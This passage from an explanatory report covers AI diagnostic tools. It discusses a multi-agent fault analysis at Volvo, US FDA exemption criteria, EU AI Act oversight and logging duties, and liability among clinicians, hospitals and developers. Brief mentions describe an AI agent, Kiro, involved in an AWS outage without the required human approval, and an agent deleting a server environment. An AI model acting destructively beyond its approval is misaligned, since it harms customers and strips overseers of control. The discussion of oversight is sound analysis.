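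A more informative test would run the single agent eight times on each incident and rank the combined results, once with the theory and once without it. It would also remove one analyst at a time and repeat the analysis. Seegers and colleagues estimated each analyst's contribution only by deleting its hypotheses from the finished lists. The regression analyst abstained in 11 cases, and its one hypothesis was wrong. All the incidents come from one company's software, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the data are confidential.

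### What engineers do with the timeline

Both experts said that the timeline had narrowed the search to the right area in eight of the 12 cases, including two of the three with the right location and the wrong explanation. A timeline can help even when every hypothesis is wrong, because most of its entries don't depend on the hypotheses. It gives the engineer a corrected time, the state of each subsystem and a short list of anomalies instead of gigabytes of data.

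The experts already knew the fix, so the useful entries may have stood out more than they would in a new investigation. A timeline can also mislead by omitting the cause, because the extraction may record nothing when a message never arrives or a value stays within its usual range.

Engineers still decide which hypothesis to check first, what evidence is enough, what to change and whether the trucks can keep running in the meantime. The ranking score can't settle these questions because it only orders the hypotheses within one incident and doesn't measure how likely any of them is. Seegers and colleagues suggest recreating the failure in simulation to test each proposed cause, which would give engineers firmer evidence than another model's assessment.

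Engineers can also anchor on the first hypothesis in the report. Dror and Kukucka (2021) note in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* that people can reach different decisions from the same information when they receive it in a different order. Like the doctors in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group, an engineer could write down an answer before opening the ranked list.

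## Who must be able to check, override and answer for a diagnosis: US and EU law

Doctors and hospitals have less freedom than Volvo's engineers to decide how to check a ranked list of causes, because the law in both the US and the EU addresses whether a clinician can check an AI tool's advice. In the US, software that allows such a check can stay outside medical device regulation. In the EU, most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk, so developers will have to design it for human oversight and hospitals will have to assign people to oversee it. If the check fails and a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who pays.

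### Four criteria for staying outside US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
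2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but developers use it to predict which products the agency will regulate.

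The first criterion depends on the form of the data. A radiologist's written report and a single blood sugar result are medical information, but a scan is an image and a continuous monitor's stream of readings is a pattern. The FDA also treats a file of genetic variants as a pattern, so DeepRare could meet this criterion when it works from coded symptoms but not when a doctor adds exome data. The dermatology system that listed diagnoses from a photograph would fail. Decision2Care could pass because it reads written scan reports.

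The third criterion limits the exemption to software for professionals. In the Boston study, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, so a commercial version that did the same would be a device.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including whose data they used, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. For each patient, the software should show the relevant findings and anything missing or unexpected in the record.

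In one of the agency's examples, a tool reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but clinicians can't see exactly which information the tool used, how the cases were distributed or which variables influenced the recommendation. The tool is therefore a device, even though the decision isn't urgent.

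Decision2Care would have a similar problem if it showed doctors only its probabilities. It could do better by showing which test results change the diagnosis when removed. A language model's written rationale has a different problem, because the facts in it may not be the real basis for the recommendation. The guidance gives little help with this. It mentions AI only in passing, and the law firm Covington notes that the FDA doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

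### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington sees no fundamental shift.

The FDA's main relaxation is for software that gives only one recommendation. In 2022, the agency expected a list of options, which was awkward for developers when only one made clinical sense. It now intends not to enforce the device requirements in such cases, as long as the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a differential diagnosis tool that may show a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". A clinician must still review, revise and finalize the result.

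*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, says software that gives a single recommendation may be "non-device". The FDA text is narrower, because the agency has changed only its enforcement policy and not its interpretation of the law. A developer who relies on that policy therefore has less legal protection than one whose product meets all four criteria.

The FDA also doesn't define when a single recommendation is appropriate. A diagnostic tool may itself calculate that the alternatives are improbable, so whether it should show only one diagnosis depends on how well calibrated it is. In the earlier example of the scan that belonged to another patient, a tool that showed only "embolism" would have left out the pneumonia and muscle strain that the doctor needed to reconsider.

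The FDA now explicitly counts time pressure against independent review, reasoning that a clinician who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. According to Covington, the agency had placed this restriction under the third criterion in 2022, where critics said it had no basis in the statute, and has now moved it to the fourth.

The guidance doesn't define how urgent a use must be to rule out the relaxed enforcement. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from test results and smoking history can qualify, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA also treats a tool that predicts hospitalization for heart failure as time-critical, without specifying how far ahead the tool predicts.

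### A ranked differential and a sepsis alarm

Two hypothetical tools illustrate the criteria. One ranks five possible causes of a patient's months-long tiredness. For each cause, it lists the findings for and against, the guideline it used and any missing tests. The other monitors hospital patients' records and raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Criterion | Ranked causes of tiredness | Sepsis alarm |
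|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met, if it uses separate test results and routine vital signs | Met with the same data, but not with hourly oxygen readings |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met with the same data |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met, because it offers a prioritized list | Not met, because it gives a specific alarm |
| 4. Independent review | Met, if the doctor can understand the basis and has time to review it | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
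| Result | Not a device | Device |

The FDA lists a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices. It would still be a device if it explained its alerts better, because a nurse whose patient is deteriorating would have no time to study the explanations.

The ranked list could also become a device if its developer offered it for emergencies. The FDA regards software that checks ECG reports and blood results for possible heart attacks as time-critical. A tool that ranks causes of sudden chest pain would probably be time-critical too, even if it showed its reasons as clearly as the tool for tiredness. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO in emergency waiting rooms, where the exemption is least likely to apply.

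If a tool is a device, the FDA can require evidence of safety and effectiveness before the developer sells it. Under the exemption, a clinician's review of each recommendation in effect replaces the agency's review of the product.

### Updated models and health records software

A developer generally needs a new FDA review for any change to a regulated device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For AI, the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer describes the intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might allow retraining on new patients' records, as long as the tool still detects at least 95% of embolisms in a fixed set of test cases.

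These rules don't apply to exempt software, so the developer of the tool for tiredness could replace its language model without asking the FDA. A hospital that wants advance notice of changes, or the right to return to an earlier version, should put those terms in its contract.

Since January 2025, US federal rules have required developers of certified health records software to give users details of any predictive tools they supply, including the data behind them and how well they performed in testing. In December 2025, the health department's technology office proposed removing these "model card" requirements. Hospitals would do well to ask for the same details in their contracts, so that their access doesn't depend on the federal rule.

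### Logs, information and the power to override in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of medical devices that use AI to meet this condition. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not meet it.

The AI Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, usually the hospital.

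| Duty | Responsible | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Developer | Make the system record events automatically; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Information (Article 13) | Developer | Explain the system's accuracy, limits and oversight measures so that users can interpret its output |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Developer | Enable people to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system |
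| Use (Article 26) | Hospital | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitor the system and suspend it if it seems dangerous; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties only partly cover the conditions for auditable and accountable diagnosis. The logging duty concerns the system's operation, so a log could meet it without recording why a doctor rejected a diagnosis. The oversight duties don't expressly guarantee enough time per patient, although a regulator could treat time as part of the necessary support.

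Article 14 also covers only part of what reversibility requires. A doctor can reject the hypothesis and a hospital can suspend the tool, but the hospital still needs its own procedure for finding affected patients and correcting their treatment.

### Why the EU duties start in 2028 or later

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Existing device law continues to apply in the meantime. The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and some critical infrastructure, apply from December 2, 2027.

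Many tools will have longer to comply. If a developer has put at least one unit of a model into use by the August 2028 date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic tool in 2031 that has none of the required logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, which may help patients in public hospitals.

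The exception keeps hospitals from suddenly losing a useful tool. It also gives developers a reason to avoid significant changes, including improvements that would make a tool easier to oversee. This matters especially for tools built on language models, whose developers may want to replace the underlying model every few months.

Medical device developers wanted a larger exception. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), had argued that they should follow one set of rules under device law instead of two in parallel. It complained that industrial AI had won an exemption after pressure from Germany but medical devices had not.

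By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where medical device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the duplicate duties there. This power covers the rules on logs, information and human oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing.

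### The right to an explanation mostly misses diagnostic devices

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people who are significantly affected by certain decisions the right to have the organization that used the AI explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It normally doesn't cover diagnostic devices, because they are usually classed as high-risk under Annex I, as medical products.

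Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a patient whom an AI tool placed too low in the emergency queue might have a right to an explanation under Article 86. A patient whose cancer a diagnostic tool ranked too low would not, and would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on access to medical records.

### Dividing fault among clinician, hospital and developer

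*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that medical liability usually depends on fault. A court asks experts whether the clinician met the accepted standard of care. An AI diagnostic tool complicates this question because it combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and may produce a conclusion that the doctor could adopt without further thought, whereas an X-ray machine only supplies information for the doctor to interpret.

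Suppose an update makes a hospital's tool rank pulmonary embolism too low. A physician who has to review ten patients an hour accepts the ranking and sends home a breathless patient whose embolism then causes lasting damage.

| Possible defendant | Argument against them | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | A competent doctor would have suspected a clot despite the ranking | The patient's notes and the time spent on the case |
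| Hospital | It allowed too little time and ignored complaints about the update | Work schedules, training records and staff reports |
| Developer | The update made the tool unsafe | Logs, earlier versions and test results |

All three could be liable. In some legal systems, the patient can recover the full amount from one of them, who then has to seek a contribution from the others.

Giorgetti and colleagues fear that clinicians will bear too much of the blame. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate, fast tool for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. Because reviewing the tool's output takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic gives each physician more patients. The physicians soon have time only to approve the output, but they are still formally responsible for the decisions. They become what Elish and Hwang called a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs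 partly to the developer or the hospital.

This argument is persuasive about workload, which physicians often don't control, but it doesn't justify removing all their liability, since that would give them less reason to check the advice. It would be fairer to consider how much information, time and authority the physician had, and to increase the hospital's or developer's share of liability if either had withheld any of these. Giorgetti and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which factors should count and how courts should weigh them.

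### Blame for following the advice, and for ignoring it

A patient can complain that a physician followed the tool's wrong advice without checking it, or that the physician rejected correct advice even though the screen displayed the right diagnosis. The endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon and colleagues' example, who doubted an AI tool's cancer warning, risked a complaint either way.

The standard of care should protect a physician who had good reasons at the time, even if the decision turned out badly. But hindsight can make reviewers too harsh, so a record of the physician's reasons, made before the outcome is known, is valuable whether the physician followed the software's advice or disagreed with it. Hospital software that requires a reason only when a physician disagrees leaves those who follow wrong advice without such a record.

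Following a tool's unusual recommendation may look reckless while few physicians use the tool, but ignoring the tool may be harder to defend once most physicians use it and it has a good record. Neither choice is automatically safe, because the standard of care depends on what a competent physician would have done with that patient.

### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

Patients in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against developers. National laws based on the revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether a hospital runs it on its own computers or uses it over the internet. A developer can be liable for injury caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless, including when the defect comes from a later update or the lack of a necessary safety update. The directive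 excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

To prove that a tool was defective, the patient must show that it failed to provide the safety people were entitled to expect. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove this, because even a good tool is sometimes wrong. In the embolism case, a sharp fall in accuracy after the update would be much stronger evidence than the one wrong ranking.

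The developer usually holds that evidence. Under the directive, a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order its disclosure, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

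For almost 20 months after December 2026, the directive will let patients request evidence from tools that the AI Act doesn't yet require to keep logs. Even after that, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, since patients generally have three years to claim once they know of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital that wants to be able to explain its decisions should keep the ranking and the software version with the patient's record for as long as it keeps the record.

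The directive leaves the physician's own liability to national law. It could still relieve some pressure on physicians, because patients who can obtain evidence from a developer have less reason to sue only their physician.

### Cloud services, vehicles and mining trucks

The FDA's criteria apply only to medicine, while the AI Act covers engineering diagnosis mainly when the system counts as a "safety component". The AI Omnibus defines this as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, software that only assists users or improves performance won't automatically count if its failure creates no such risk.

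A tool that looks for the cause of failed payments in an online shop would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules. An agent that controls repairs to critical digital infrastructure might fall under them if its failure could endanger people or property, even though the diagnostic task could be the same.

For most cloud tools, the main controls are contracts, cybersecurity law and the company's own procedures. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents, but it doesn't give customers the right to see why an agent identified the database as the cause of a fault. A company rule at Amazon normally required a second person's approval, which was missing when Kiro was involved in the AWS outage.

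The Product Liability Directive adds little here, because it compensates individuals mainly for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A shop that loses a day's sales because an agent deleted a server environment would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

Driverless mining trucks are machinery, which the European Union removed from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the Act's rules on logs, information, human oversight and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. The rules they must reflect don't include Article 26, so a mine operator won't necessarily have the same duties as a hospital to assign and support human overseers. Cars and other road vehicles have their own approval rules, and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't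 apply to them directly either.

Volvo's diagnostic system would probably not be a safety component, because engineers use it after a failure and it doesn't control the truck. But a wrong diagnosis could lead them to return a dangerous truck to service. The protections against that are the safety case, local mine safety law such as the reporting rules in New South Wales, and the engineers who approve the repair.

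### Can the person really check the output?

The US exemption and the EU's oversight duties both rest on the assumption that a person can recognize a wrong recommendation if the software provides enough information. The randomized trials in which doctors followed planted errors cast doubt on this, and critics of the "clinician in the loop" argue that such oversight often becomes routine approval.

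The FDA distinguishes two forms of automation bias: following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A misplaced green check mark in AI Consult creates the second risk. In response, the agency keeps urgent decisions outside the exemption and recommends that developers put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader.

Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer research, including the planted-error trial in Pakistan and the CORA study, supports the concern.

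Neither study compared urgent with unhurried decisions, so they don't establish that urgency makes automation bias worse. They raise a more awkward problem for the FDA: doctors can also miss errors when they have time to check. This casts doubt on the exempt tools, for which the clinician's review replaces the agency's.

The EU relies more on the people and institutions that use the tool. Developers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and hospitals must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. But Giorgetti and colleagues point out that Article 14 gives no detailed guidance on how to make oversight effective. The EU has instructed the Commission to publish guidelines on these duties. It has also softened the general duty to train staff in AI, so employers must now take measures to support training but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

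Neither the FDA nor the EU sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch. The FDA comes closest by noting that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can independently review the software's recommendations. A developer could include wrong recommendations in such a test and report how many the clinicians rejected. If clinicians accepted most of the wrong ones, the developer would struggle to argue that the software enabled independent review, however clearly it displayed its reasons.
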